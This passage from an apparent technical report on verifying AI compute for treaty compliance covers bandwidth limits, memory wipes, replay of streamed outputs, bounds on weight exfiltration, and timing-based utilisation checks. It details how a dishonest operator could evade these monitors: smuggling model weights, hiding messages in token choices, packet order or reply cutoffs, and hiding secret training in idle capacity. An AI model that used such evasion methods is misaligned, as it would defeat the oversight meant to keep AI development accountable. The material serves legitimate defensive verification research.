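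But the tenfold figure may be too pessimistic, because it covers only the time a rack needs to send its own update. If 1,000 racks exchanged updates directly, each would receive about 27 terabytes, which would take a month at 10 megabytes a second. A server could add up the updates first and send each rack only the sum, but the sum would probably compress less well than the separate updates. It is also unclear how much the compression lowers the model's quality, because nobody has compared Covenant-72B with the same model trained in the ordinary way.

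### What the limit costs honest services

Ten megabytes a second is enough for text services if they package their output efficiently. A rack at full output would need 29 megabytes a second in the wasteful format that Cankaya and colleagues assumed for their storage estimate, but only about 3 if it sent tokens in groups of ten, as they suggest.

Caches are a bigger problem because operators like to move them between racks to balance the load. Moving the example model's 3.3-terabyte cache would take almost four days, while rebuilding it from the text on another rack takes under two minutes at 30 per cent utilization. The operator would therefore either keep each conversation on one rack or spend compute rebuilding the cache.

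Staged caches also save incoming bandwidth. In the earlier example of an agent session with 200 calls, sending the full context with every call takes about 226 megabytes. If the rack keeps the context and receives only the additions, the session takes 2.25 megabytes. Resending the full context is easier to verify, but a hundred such sessions would use the rack's whole incoming allowance for about 38 minutes.

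The limit is poorly suited to video, because a rack could receive only 16 streams at once at 5 megabits a second each. Allowing 1,000 streams would mean raising the limit to 625 megabytes a second, and a compressed update for a trillion-parameter model could then enter in 44 seconds. SparseLoCo computes for five minutes between updates, so the higher limit would hardly slow it.

One contributor to Plan A has a related worry about incoming video. Agents that watch a computer screen, and later robots, may need a lot of it, and in the reinforcement-learning scheme the hidden chips could use the allowance for video to send new weights back to the racks.

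### Memory challenges

A verifier can also test what a machine holds in its memory. In a memory challenge, as Cankaya describes it, the verifier asks for data from unpredictable positions and times the answers, which can show that certain data is present. If the verifier first has the prover fill the entire memory with random data, the challenge can also show that nothing else is there, because random data can't be compressed to make room.

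Without the deadline, the prover could keep hidden data in memory and fetch the random data from elsewhere. Reading a machine's own working memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds. Fetching data from another machine over a fast network adds one to two microseconds, which a well-placed probe should be able to detect. Cankaya doesn't know of anyone who has shown this in practice for two neighbouring servers. Most existing methods need a probe very close to the memory, so he treats memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps.

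Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, explain that a prover can trivially defeat such proofs if it can hand the calculation to another device. Their protocol aims to work with less strict isolation. The hardware firm Amodo Design adapted it to AI servers:

1. The verifier sends the prover a short random seed.
2. The prover starts a minimal operating system and fills its memory with values calculated from the seed. Each value is a hash that depends on earlier values.
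3. The prover keeps only those values that would take many steps to calculate again, and discards the rest.
4. The verifier asks for the values at random positions and allows only a short time for each answer.
5. The verifier compares the answers with values that it has calculated itself.

Generating the data on the device avoids the delay of sending it over the network. According to Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, filling a rack requires about 500 terabytes of data, which would take two to three hours to send over an ordinary 400-gigabit link.

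The third step prevents the prover from leaving memory empty and calculating the missing values on request. Let q be the number of hashes that a cheating prover can compute before the deadline, and γ the fewest needed to recover a discarded value. The wipe is secure if q < γ. Amodo Design measured 40.9 million hashes a second on an ordinary server processor and assumed a deadline of one millisecond, so q is 40,900. The method requires γ to be a power of two, so they set it to 65,536, the smallest one above q.

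How many positions the verifier has to check depends on how much hidden data would matter. If the prover leaves a fraction f of the memory unfilled, k random queries discover this with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 150 gigabytes of a system's 15 terabytes of storage were hidden, or 1 per cent, the verifier would need 459 queries for a 99 per cent chance of finding the hidden part. Finding a single hidden gigabyte with the same confidence would take about 69,000 queries.

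A one-millisecond deadline prevents the prover from recalculating values on the processor that Amodo Design tested, but the prover could still store them on another machine in the building, because a millisecond is long enough to fetch data from it hundreds of times. The verifier must therefore wipe all the connected machines at once or disconnect them from each other. Amodo Design makes the same point about disks and servers, since a prover could move data from one to the next if the verifier wiped them one at a time. A prover might also cheat with a hidden device that hashes much faster than an ordinary processor, and the verifier would need physical inspections to rule this out.

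### Amodo Design's first wipe test

Amodo Design began with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A program wiped more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. The hardest part was deciding which memory the program could overwrite without crashing the operating system.

The firm then measured the speed of the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Filling 130 gibibytes takes about 4.4 billion values of 32 bytes each, but the processor has to compute about 2,000 times as many because it discards the ones that are easy to recalculate. By the first calculation, this would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many small sections, each with its own set of values, made the process much faster while still meeting the security condition. Scaled up to one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, the wipe would take 43 minutes. This replaces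 an earlier figure that Amodo Design withdrew because the calculation had left out part of the security requirement.

The 43 minutes cover working memory and the memory on the AI chips, but not the disks. Amodo Design tested a one-terabyte disk with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and filling the disk took around an hour and 35 minutes. From this, the firm estimated that filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

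Nobody timed a provable wipe of a rack, although online discussion of Plan A cites these results as showing that one took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. The 24 hours are extrapolated from a single disk, as if the prover wrote to the disks one after another. If the 15 terabytes were spread across 15 such disks and the prover could fill them in parallel, the wipe would take about as long as for one disk.

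The 100 terabytes are also hard to reconcile with Amodo Design's own conclusion that less than one gibibyte should remain unwiped. The larger figure probably refers to disks that the faster method skips. A GB200 rack has 18 trays, and 15 terabytes in each would total 270 terabytes.

Even one gibibyte could matter, because it can hold about 80 copies of the low-rank update discussed earlier, at 13 megabytes each. If every tray keeps a gibibyte, a rack could hold about 19 gigabytes, or 70 per cent of a compressed trillion-parameter update. The test did not cover the memory in network switches, and Cankaya lists leftover capacity in flash storage as an open question.

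### Wiping often enough to matter

Plan A defends memory wipes as a second layer of protection, in case data leaks through channels that the taps miss or the verification leaves small gaps. The first layer is the verifier's check on what leaves the rack. That check may seem sufficient, because a secret model is of little use to the prover if none of its outputs can get out.

They also make bandwidth limits much stronger. After each wipe, the rack may reload only F. To continue a secret training run, it must also bring back every change the run has made to the weights since it started, and the run changes nearly all of them. A compressed update covering only the last 30 steps is not enough.

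At 10 megabytes a second, reloading a trillion changed weights in an 8-bit format takes 28 hours, so the prover never finishes if the verifier wipes the rack once a day. A prover who could store each change in two bits would need only about seven hours and could train for the rest of the day. Wiping every six hours would prevent this too. To get around that schedule, the prover would need a training method that keeps the model very close to F.

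At 43 minutes per wipe, one wipe a day takes up 3 per cent of the rack's time, and four take up 12 per cent. If each wipe took 24 hours, daily wipes would leave the rack no time for other work. Each wipe also destroys the caches, which the operator has to rebuild from text if users want to continue their conversations.

The disks are therefore the main obstacle, and the contributor suggests keeping them out of the racks. After a wipe, a separate store would reload the approved weights over a fast connection, because reloading a trillion-parameter model at the ordinary limit of 10 megabytes per second would take 28 hours. The store would need its own safeguards, since the fast connection could also carry a secret model. At the very least, a tap on the connection would have to compare all the data passing through with the approved hashes.

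Another suggestion is to cut the rack's power until its working memory loses its contents, which might take less time than filling the memory with random data. The verifier would need to confirm that the power stayed off long enough, because memory chips can retain data for a while without power.

None of these arrangements is ready for use. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the plan's methods, Amodo Design rated progress on memory wipes as "uncertain" and work on bandwidth limits as "not started".

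## Outputs sent while the computation runs

A chat service usually starts sending a reply before the model has finished generating it. The definition in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* pairs one input x with one output y, but the service sends a streamed output in hundreds of parts, and new input may arrive between them. The verifier therefore needs to know which parts belong to the same piece and what each part may depend on.

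### How a reply leaves the data centre

A language model computes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The service sends each token as soon as it is ready, often in its own message, so that users don't have to wait for the full reply. In the OpenAI format that Cankaya and colleagues use for their estimates, each message also contains an identifier, the creation time, the model's name and a field that marks the end of the reply. These fields add about 200 bytes to a token that is only about four bytes of text.

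If each of a rack's 72 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second and each reply grows by one token every 30 milliseconds, the rack serves about 4,300 users at once, and their packets leave mixed together.

Mixed traffic makes the hashes harder to check. In the earlier example, a hash of 150 packets covered one reply and the start of the next, but in mixed traffic it could cover one token from each of 150 replies. To reproduce the hash, the prover would need all 150 prompts and everything the model had written in response. With prompts of 10,000 tokens and the example model's 100 billion active parameters, checking those 150 tokens would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP.

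If the gateway sorted packets by connection before hashing them, each hash would cover a continuous stretch of one reply. The warden already keeps a table of connections, so the sorting seems feasible. But a group of 150 tokens would take about four and a half seconds to fill, and the verifier would learn roughly how long each reply was.

### Dividing a reply into pieces

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens and receives a reply of 1,000. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a model with 10^11 active parameters uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The prover could treat the whole reply as one piece or make each part of the stream a separate piece. If the parts are separate, the model needs the context for each one, so either a replay server can process the context again each time or the prover can carry it over in the cache. The figures below are calculated from the definition, not measured.

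| Division | Largest input besides F | Largest compute for one piece | Sum over all pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply as one piece | 22.5 kilobytes | 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP |
| Ten tokens per piece, context processed anew | 25 kilobytes | 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^17 FLOP |
| One token per piece, context processed anew | 25 kilobytes | 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP |
| One token per piece, cache carried over | 36 gigabytes | 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP |

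Cutting the reply into smaller pieces does not allow a lower compute limit. The last token of a 1,000-token reply depends on the prompt and the 999 tokens before it, so reproducing that token from the beginning takes as much compute as reproducing the whole reply. Smaller pieces help only in sessions so long that the model drops the early text from its context.

Reprocessing the context for every token makes the sum about 950 times as large, so the sum would be an even worse budget here than in the earlier agent session, where it was 70 times too large.

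Carrying the cache over gives the correct sum, but the cache is 36 gigabytes, about 12,000 times the 3-megabyte input limit. Someone could also hide a lot of data in it, since it is larger than the compressed update for a trillion-parameter model in the earlier training example.

The best choice for an ordinary reply is to make it one piece. The cache then stays inside the piece, and the prover declares the 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP that the chips performed.

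### What each part may depend on

Once a piece contains several inputs and outputs, their order matters. A part that has already left can depend only on inputs that arrived before it. If the parts of an output are y₁, y₂ and so on, then

y_k must follow from F, the earlier parts y₁ … y_(k−1), and the inputs that arrived before y_k left.

Without this condition, a prover could explain any output after the fact. Suppose the cluster sends out 300 kilobytes of a secretly trained model at noon. An accomplice outside receives the data and sends it back in as a prompt a minute later. If the verifier ignores which came first, the prover can put the output and the prompt in one piece and claim that the model was repeating the user's text. The replay would show no mismatch, and the prover could send out the whole model this way.

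A verifier can enforce the condition during replay by giving the server its inputs one at a time. The verifier sends the first input, then withholds the second until the server has returned the outputs that precede it in the record. The prover can still own the server, since the verifier only needs to control when each input goes in.

The recorded times are slightly imprecise because the gateway holds packets briefly, for 10 milliseconds in one of Cankaya and colleagues' estimates. The verifier could allow for this by requiring an input to arrive at least 20 milliseconds before any output attributed to it. This requirement should rarely affect honest services, since even one step of the model takes about 30 milliseconds.

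Users sometimes interrupt a reply or add to their request while the model is writing. The prover then has to record the token at which the new input took effect. If the software could have applied the input at any of the next ten tokens, the choice gives a dishonest prover about 3.3 bits of freedom, which hardly matters.

The times at which outputs are sent are much less useful for measuring compute. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 30 seconds to send, and in that time a rack of 72 chips can perform 2.2 × 10^18 operations, roughly a thousand times as many as the reply needs. Work for other users may account for most of the difference, but the verifier can judge this only by adding up all the work the rack did in that time.

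### Agent sessions

In an agent session, outputs come back as inputs, because the model's next call includes its earlier requests for tools and their results.

Lucid Computing would keep tools outside the pod. Under its design, which nobody has yet built or attacked, a pod may only answer requests. To use a tool, the pod sends out a short, structured description of it, and software outside the pod runs the tool and submits the result as a new request. The company considers this the most burdensome part of its design for developers, because it rules out running tools in the pod and keeping a session's state there. It helps a verifier with taps, because every tool result crosses the boundary after the output that called the tool, so the record shows the order.

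Outputs that are fed back in as input can hide earlier cheating. Suppose the fifth call in a conversation sends out secretly computed data and the sixth call takes that data as input. The sixth call will pass replay because its output follows from its input, and only a replay of the fifth call would reveal the fraud. Checking only the final answer would miss it, so the verifier must give every call the same chance of being selected for replay.

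The prover and verifier also have to agree on how many calls to put in one piece. The earlier example had 200 calls that each added 5,000 tokens. If 1,000 of the tokens in each call are the model's output, the session produces 450 kilobytes of output. This exceeds the 300-kilobyte output limit, so the session can't be a single piece.

| Division of the session | Number of pieces | Compute to replay all of them |
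|---|---|---|
| Each call separately | 200 | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 20 calls together | 10 | 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Whole session | 1 | 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, but it breaks the output limit |

These figures include attention. Groups of 20 calls reduce the compute needed for replay by a factor of almost 18 compared with separate calls, and each group stays within all three limits.

### Measuring the information that replay can't explain

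*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how far an output departs from what a permitted computation would have produced, whereas an exact-match replay shows only whether the two are identical. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype and does not require either side to trust the other's hardware.

The prover's machines can communicate with the outside only through an interlock, a device that the verifier controls. The interlock records commitments to all traffic in encrypted form. From time to time, the verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well.

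A standard measure from information theory explains why good prediction leaves little room for a hidden message. If the permitted computation gives a token the probability p, the token contains

−log₂ p bits

of information that the computation doesn't explain. A token with a probability of 99 per cent contains about 0.015 bits, and one with a probability of 50 per cent contains 1 bit. If all 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, each contains 17.6 bits. To send a hidden message, the prover has to choose between tokens. When only one token is plausible, any other choice stands out.

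Language models normally choose at random among several plausible tokens, which would leave plenty of room to hide information in the output. But the random choices come from a number called the seed, and a verifier who knows the seed can repeat them and so predict almost every token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this to catch an attacker who controls an inference server and tries to smuggle out the model's weights in its replies. On a model with 30 billion parameters, their method cut the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. The maximum for that model is about 17 bits per token, and 0.5 per cent of that is roughly 0.1 bits, which is where Cankaya and colleagues get their worst-case figure.

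The prover must not choose the seed freely, because it could try seeds until the reply contained its message. The gateway's method of combining random numbers from both sides would prevent this.

At 0.1 bits per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens can hide 100 bits, compared with 17,600 if the prover chooses every token. Large services send so much text that this remaining capacity still matters. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that inference servers output around a terabyte of tokens a day. At that volume, sending out a one-terabyte model would take a day or two through an unchecked channel and at least 200 days through a checked one.

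The prover also does better by slightly altering every reply than by sending a few entirely false ones. At the earlier sampling rate of one in a thousand, the prover could expect to send about a thousand false replies before one is caught. At 1,000 tokens each, those replies contain 2.2 megabytes. A cluster of 100,000 chips at full output could hide the same amount in less than a second at 0.1 bits per token, and no challenge would expose it.

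Even a tight bound on output size does not rule out a large secret experiment, because the prover needs only a few bits to report which of two designs worked better.

### Hidden messages outside the text

The parts of a stream other than its tokens can also carry messages. A random 128-bit identifier attached to each reply would give the prover more room for messages than the reply's 1,000 checked tokens. The gateway's warden doesn't remove such fields, because it rewrites only packet headers. Cankaya and colleagues would rely on rules limiting how much unverifiable data, such as precise timestamps or chip temperatures, may leave the site.

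The order of packets is a bigger problem, because the prover controls every connection at once. On a link of 100 gigabits a second, a 10-millisecond window holds up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. By varying the number of packets, the prover could send about 19 bits per window. If each packet belonged to a different user and the prover could arrange them in any order, the order could carry about 11 million bits per window, or more than a gigabit a second. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues propose sending a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, in an order set by the warden. The prover could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

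A prover can also break off a reply and blame faulty hardware. If a reply can have up to 8,000 tokens, the point at which it stops conveys up to 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's records of training Llama 3 that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 hardware failures a day, so a prover who kept to the normal rate could send about a kilobit a day. That is far too slow for sending a model but enough for sending the result of an experiment. The verifier could look for unusual failure rates, or the warden could interrupt some replies at random to obscure the signal.

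Encryption adds another risk for the interlock, because a prover that chooses the encryption keys can encode a message in its choice. The keys may therefore also have to come from random numbers that both sides supply.

### Three ways to keep the recomputation secret

To answer a challenge, someone has to run the permitted computation on the prover's confidential data. The proposal for bounding unexplained information gives three options.

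The prover can recompute the output on its own machines inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. The verifier then knows that the answer isn't coming from elsewhere, but the prover has to be sure that the enclosure doesn't leak its secrets. Alternatively, the verifier can bring its own machines into an enclosure that the prover controls. The verifier can then trust the calculation more easily, and the prover controls what leaves, but the prover's weights and users' prompts pass through a rival's hardware.

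A streamed reply can be recomputed without generating it again. A model can process the prompt and the finished reply together and calculate the probability of every token in one pass, which is faster. On the prover's machines, this is safe only if the verifier knows that they run the approved code, because a dishonest program could look up each next token in the reply it had received.

The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else about it. These proofs still take a lot of computation. In one researcher's experiments, posted online, proving a single token of a very small model took more than a million times as long as computing it. An operator who set aside 0.1 per cent of its compute could therefore prove one token in a billion. For a cluster producing 200 million tokens a second, that is one proof every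 five seconds, which may be enough for random checks.

If a proof also has to cover the processing of a 10,000-token prompt, it takes about 10,000 times as long, and the cluster could complete one only every 14 hours. The prover could instead commit to the cache and prove a single step that starts from it, but a false step could then insert false data into the cache as well as send out a false token. For Kimi K3, this raises the data a false step can carry from two or three bytes to about 30 kilobytes. With one check per billion tokens, the prover could expect to pass on about 30 terabytes before being caught, more than the model's entire training state.

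The same researcher found that proofs were about ten times faster for a simplified version of the model that used only whole numbers. Its outputs sometimes differed from the real model's, which left room for about 0.3 bits per token.

### From token counts to FLOP

A well-predicted reply doesn't prove that the prover used the compute it declared. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to inflate a declaration without changing any output:

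- The prover claims to have run the same workload more often than it did.
- The declared code contains calculations that have no effect on the result, and the prover skips them.
- The prover declares a large model but predicts its outputs with less compute, perhaps after designing the model to make this possible.

Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations the hardest to deal with, but the third method could also free a lot of capacity. The operator in the earlier budget declared 3.02 × 10^24 FLOP a day for a model with 100 billion active parameters. If a model a tenth of that size could produce the same tokens, the operator would have about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day to spare, enough for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP in less than four days. An ordinary small model would disagree with the large one too often to pass a strict check, so the danger comes mainly from small models built to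 reproduce the large one's output.

Chips process many users' replies together in batches, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* adds that an operator could slip unreported requests into these batches.

Counting the tokens that crossed the boundary is not enough to calculate FLOP, even for an honest declaration, because many models write hidden reasoning before they answer. If the model in the example writes 20,000 such tokens before its 1,000-token reply, the computation rises from 2.2 × 10^15 to 6.2 × 10^15 FLOP, but the traffic looks the same.

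Caching, by contrast, can let a prover declare more compute than it used. Suppose the user asks a follow-up question of 200 tokens and gets an answer of 500. If the first exchange is still in the cache, the model processes only these 700 tokens, which takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. A prover who falsely claimed that the cache was empty could declare all 11,700 tokens in the conversation, about 17 times as many.

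Commercial customers have a similar problem, because they pay for tokens they can't count. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) presents TokenProv, a system for checking the bills of AI services. It separately counts the input tokens the model processed, read from the cache and added to the cache, the reasoning tokens, and the tokens returned. To estimate FLOP, a verifier would add the processed input tokens to all generated tokens, including hidden reasoning, and multiply the sum by 2 × A. Calculating the attention term would also require the context lengths.

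TokenProv can tie these counts to the computation in two ways:

1. A trusted execution environment signs a record of each call, with the input, the output, and hashes of the machine's state before and after. The auditor checks that each call starts from an accepted earlier state, which makes it hard to invent or swap a cache.
2. The provider commits to the details of the computation in its receipt and proves the counts cryptographically only if there is an audit.

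The signed records would let a prover carry the cache from one piece to the next without the verifier having to rebuild it, if both sides trusted the signing hardware, which rival states have little reason to do.

In tests of provider-signed receipts on five models, the system ran at between 94.4 and 107.4 per cent of its normal speed and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. In a separate test with eight calls, the delay fell from 1.2 seconds to less than 9 milliseconds when the proofs were postponed until an audit, although the provider still has to produce them if an audit comes. The auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries that the researchers tried, even though each had a valid signature.

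TokenProv was built to stop providers from overcharging, and a prover hiding a secret workload has the same incentive to exaggerate its token counts. In billing, customers keep independent records and want the total to be low. A treaty might lack this safeguard, because a state could supply its own customers and have them confirm whatever it declared. The audit also covers only calls that left some record, and no customer would hold a receipt for a secret training run.

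## Accounting for compute declared as unspent

A secret training run whose results stay inside the cluster produces no outgoing data that a verifier could replay. But the run still occupies chips, so the verifier can look for it in the capacity that the operator declares as unspent. In the earlier example of a cluster with 100,000 chips, the operator declared 35 per cent of capacity for serving customers. The other 65 per cent is 5.6 × 10^24 operations a day, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than two days. An honest operator could easily have the same amount of unspent capacity.

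### Where honest spare capacity comes from

Demand for AI services rises and falls during the day, and operators buy enough chips for the busiest hours. If demand swings evenly between half the peak and the full peak, a quarter of the cluster's chips are idle on average.

Failures explain much less. At the failure rate in Meta's records, a cluster of this size would have about 48 failures a day. If each one took an eight-chip server offline for three days, about 1 per cent of the chips would be under repair at any time.

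The largest share comes from chips that are working but waiting for their own memory. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note posted online in December 2025, gives a rule for the time a chip needs:

time ≈ max(F / R, m / B)

Here F is the number of operations, R the chip's peak rate, m the number of bytes it must move to or from memory, and B the speed of that memory, which is about 3,200 gigabytes a second on an H100. The chips have to read all the model's weights to generate one more token for each user. Suppose eight chips hold the example model with 100 billion parameters and serve 100 users with short contexts. The arithmetic takes 2.5 milliseconds, but reading the 200 gigabytes of weights takes 7.8 milliseconds, so the chips use at most 32 per cent of their peak rate. They use a larger share when they process prompts, because they can handle many tokens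 each time they read the weights.

With these assumptions, the cluster's day might look like this:

| State of the chips | Share of capacity | FLOP a day |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work | 35% | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Waiting during declared work | 39% | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Idle for lack of demand | 25% | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Under repair | 1% | 9 × 10^22 |

A dishonest operator could give the same explanation and use the waiting and idle time for a secret run. How long the run would take depends on the share of capacity that the verifier leaves unexplained:

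| Unexplained share | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.8 days | 18 days |
| 20% | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 5% | 23 days | 7.6 months |
| 1% | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 0.1% | 3.2 years | 32 years |

These times assume that the secret run uses every spare operation. If it used a more realistic 40 per cent, the 23-day run would take 58 days. A cautious verifier would still plan for the shorter time, since it can't observe how efficient the secret software is.

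The limits on pieces of work alone don't close this gap, because a group of chips that trains for a month and sends nothing out produces no pair that could break a limit. To support the claim in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* for such chips, a verifier needs either a way to account for their time or a boundary tight enough to stop them from exchanging training updates.

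### Switching idle chips off

Cutting the power is the simplest way to enforce a declaration that chips did nothing. To confirm that they are off, the verifier needs a meter it trusts on the circuit that supplies them. In the example, about 25,000 chips are idle on average. Based on the peak of 8.4 kilowatts measured on an eight-chip server, they would draw about 26 megawatts at full load, which is easy to distinguish from the draw of chips that are off.

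A single meter for the whole site would be much less useful. A secret job on 5,000 chips would add about 5 megawatts to a total of up to 105 megawatts, and ordinary changes in demand can easily be that large. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection, but expects that identifying AI work will also require other signals.

Turning chips off lowers electricity costs, but the operator loses flexibility because a rack that has been without power has to reload its model. At the limit of 10 megabytes a second discussed for Plan A, the example model's 200 gigabytes would take more than five and a half hours to load, too long to respond to an evening peak. The operator could keep the weights on a disk in the rack, but disks make memory wipes slow.

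A prover could bypass the meter with a second power cable, or remove the chips and use them elsewhere while leaving empty servers on the metered circuit. Inspectors therefore have to check the wiring and count the chips. And the method works only for chips that are not in use. Even with every idle and broken chip switched off, the remaining chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days using only the time they would otherwise spend waiting.

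### Filling the waiting time with checkable work

An operator can use up the waiting time by running filler, calculations whose only purpose is to occupy the chips in a way the verifier can check. This is a form of proof of work, which Bitcoin uses to make its participants use computing power. Bitcoin's hashing would be a poor filler because it leaves an AI chip's matrix units free to run matrix multiplications, which make up over 90 per cent of a language model's arithmetic.

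*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle made of matrix multiplications instead. The verifier sends the chip a random number and a timestamp, which the chip uses to generate two matrices and then multiplies the matrices together. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations. For n = 16,384, that is 8.8 × 10¹² operations, or about 9 milliseconds at full speed.

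Checking the product C of two matrices A and B is much cheaper than calculating it. The verifier picks a random list of n numbers, r, and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r.

This takes about 6n² operations, roughly 5,500 times fewer than the multiplication. But the verifier needs C, which is 537 megabytes and would take almost a minute to send at 10 megabytes a second. It would be more practical for the prover to return a hash of each product and for the verifier to recompute a sample in full.

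Filling all the waiting time in the example would take about 390 billion products a day. A verifier who recomputed one in 10,000 would need about four chips running at full speed. The prover could expect to skip about 10,000 products before the verifier caught one, which would free only 9 × 10^16 operations. Sampling is therefore a good way to confirm that the prover delivered the filler.

The verifier will find it harder to confirm that the filler took as much computation as it assumed. Strassen's method, published in 1969, multiplies large matrices with up to an eighth fewer multiplications each time it is applied. If the puzzle used whole numbers, the result would be identical, and a prover might free up to an eighth of the filler time, or about 5 per cent of the cluster's capacity. With floating-point numbers, a different method usually produces slightly different rounding errors, so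 the hashes would not match. To check those hashes, however, the verifier would have to reproduce the chip's rounding exactly.

The prover could also have hidden chips elsewhere calculate the filler, freeing its well-connected cluster for secret training. The hidden chips might be too badly connected to train a model themselves, but small groups of them could still solve matrix puzzles, because each puzzle needs only a short random number as input and a hash as output. Monfared and colleagues rely on timing to prevent this and argue that it would be difficult to answer in time with ordinary processors, small AI chips or remote clouds.

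The main doubt is whether filler can run alongside inference without slowing it down. An online reviewer of Plan A doubted that padding the arithmetic in this way could bring utilization to 99 per cent without slowing inference more than tenfold. Moving the matrices in the example puzzle to and from memory once would use only about 6 per cent of the memory bandwidth, so filler and inference might not have to compete for it. In practice, though, a chip has to read parts of the matrices many times, and it may also reach its power limit and slow down. Filler would need to be tested on real inference software before an agreement could rely on it.

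Filler also wastes electricity. If it raised the cluster's consumption by 40 megawatts, the operator would pay an extra $28 million a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Rivals in a tense arms-control agreement may accept that cost, but a domestic regulator that can demand documents instead would have trouble justifying it.

### Timing how quickly a chip responds

Monfared and colleagues focus mainly on measuring how busy a chip is. They consider four situations, ranging from one in which the verifier trusts both the computer and the AI chip, but only within the vendor's confidential mode, to the hardest, in which the verifier trusts neither. They concentrate on this hardest case because even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and whoever controls the computer can reset or forge the chip's own counters.

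Their method sends the chip tasks and times the answers:

| Task | What the chip has to do | What a slow answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try many inputs until one has a hash below a target value | Other work competing for its parallel units or memory |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices generated from a random number | Other work on its matrix units |
| Delay function | Square large numbers many times, each step using the last result | Interruptions during a long sequence |
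| Memory residency test | Hash a large amount of data | Data stored outside the chip's own memory |

In each round, the verifier starts a timer and sends a batch of tasks. The chip solves them and returns one combined hash. The verifier checks the hash, subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay from the elapsed time, and averages the times over many rounds. If the required rate is λ rounds per second, the chip passes when its average time is at most 1/λ seconds.

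The tasks differ in how many rounds they need. Finding a suitable hash depends on luck, and the solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average of k rounds therefore has a relative error of about 1/√k. A secret job that took 5 per cent of a chip's speed would lengthen the average by about 5 per cent, and the verifier would need about 1,600 rounds to distinguish that slowdown from luck at two standard errors. A matrix multiplication takes nearly the same time on every run, so the verifier would need far fewer rounds for that task.

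Monfared and colleagues tested how the tasks respond to competing work, including language-model inference, and to pressure on the chip's memory. They conclude that delays can reveal meaningful patterns of use, but describe the measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. They also warn that proof of work adds considerable power use and heat.

For unspent capacity, the bigger problem is that a prover can run a secret job between measurements, pausing it whenever a task arrives and resuming it after answering. If each task lasts one second and the verifier sends one a minute, the chip is free for the other 59 seconds. One spare chip could also answer for 60 others, unless the verifier tests them all at the same moment. More frequent tasks leave less free time, but tasks that occupy the chip continuously are filler and have the same drawbacks.

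### Keeping the memory full

A secret training run needs memory as well as arithmetic. The December 2025 research note examines whether a verifier could use a "memory exhaustion protocol" to keep a prover's memory so full that almost no room remains for anything except permitted work. The protocol runs for the whole period under inspection, unlike a memory wipe, which clears a machine at one moment.

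The note starts with the case where the prover is supposed to compute nothing at all. In the simplest version, the verifier fills 99 per cent of the memory with random data at the start and asks for it back at the end. Sending that much data is slow: at the 0.1 gigabytes a second that the note assumes, filling an H100's roughly 100 gigabytes would take over 16 minutes. A second version needs much less traffic:

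1. The verifier sends 100 random bits. The prover uses a deliberately slow function to expand them into data that fills 99 per cent of the memory.
2. The verifier sends another 100 random bits, and the prover expands these with a fast function into a second string of the same length.
3. The prover multiplies the two strings bit by bit, adds up the results and returns whether the sum is odd or even.
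4. The verifier repeats steps 2 and 3 continuously. It reports the prover if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice as long as an honest one.

A prover who had thrown away part of the data would have to recalculate it with the slow function and would miss the deadline. Guessing would succeed half the time on one question but almost never on a long series.

On a real machine, the prover could move some of the data to a disk. An H100 reads 99 gigabytes of its own memory in about 31 milliseconds, while a disk supplies about 10 gigabytes a second. If reading the memory were the only step that took time, a deadline of 62 milliseconds would let the prover fetch about 0.6 gigabytes from the disk. Expanding the second string also takes time, so the real deadline would have to be longer, and the prover could keep more data on the disk. The prover could also run part of the calculation on the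 computer's ordinary processor. The note describes this second attack as worrying and suggests replacing the bit-by-bit calculation with a matrix multiplication, which AI chips do much faster than ordinary processors. Nobody had tried the protocol on an H100 when the note appeared.

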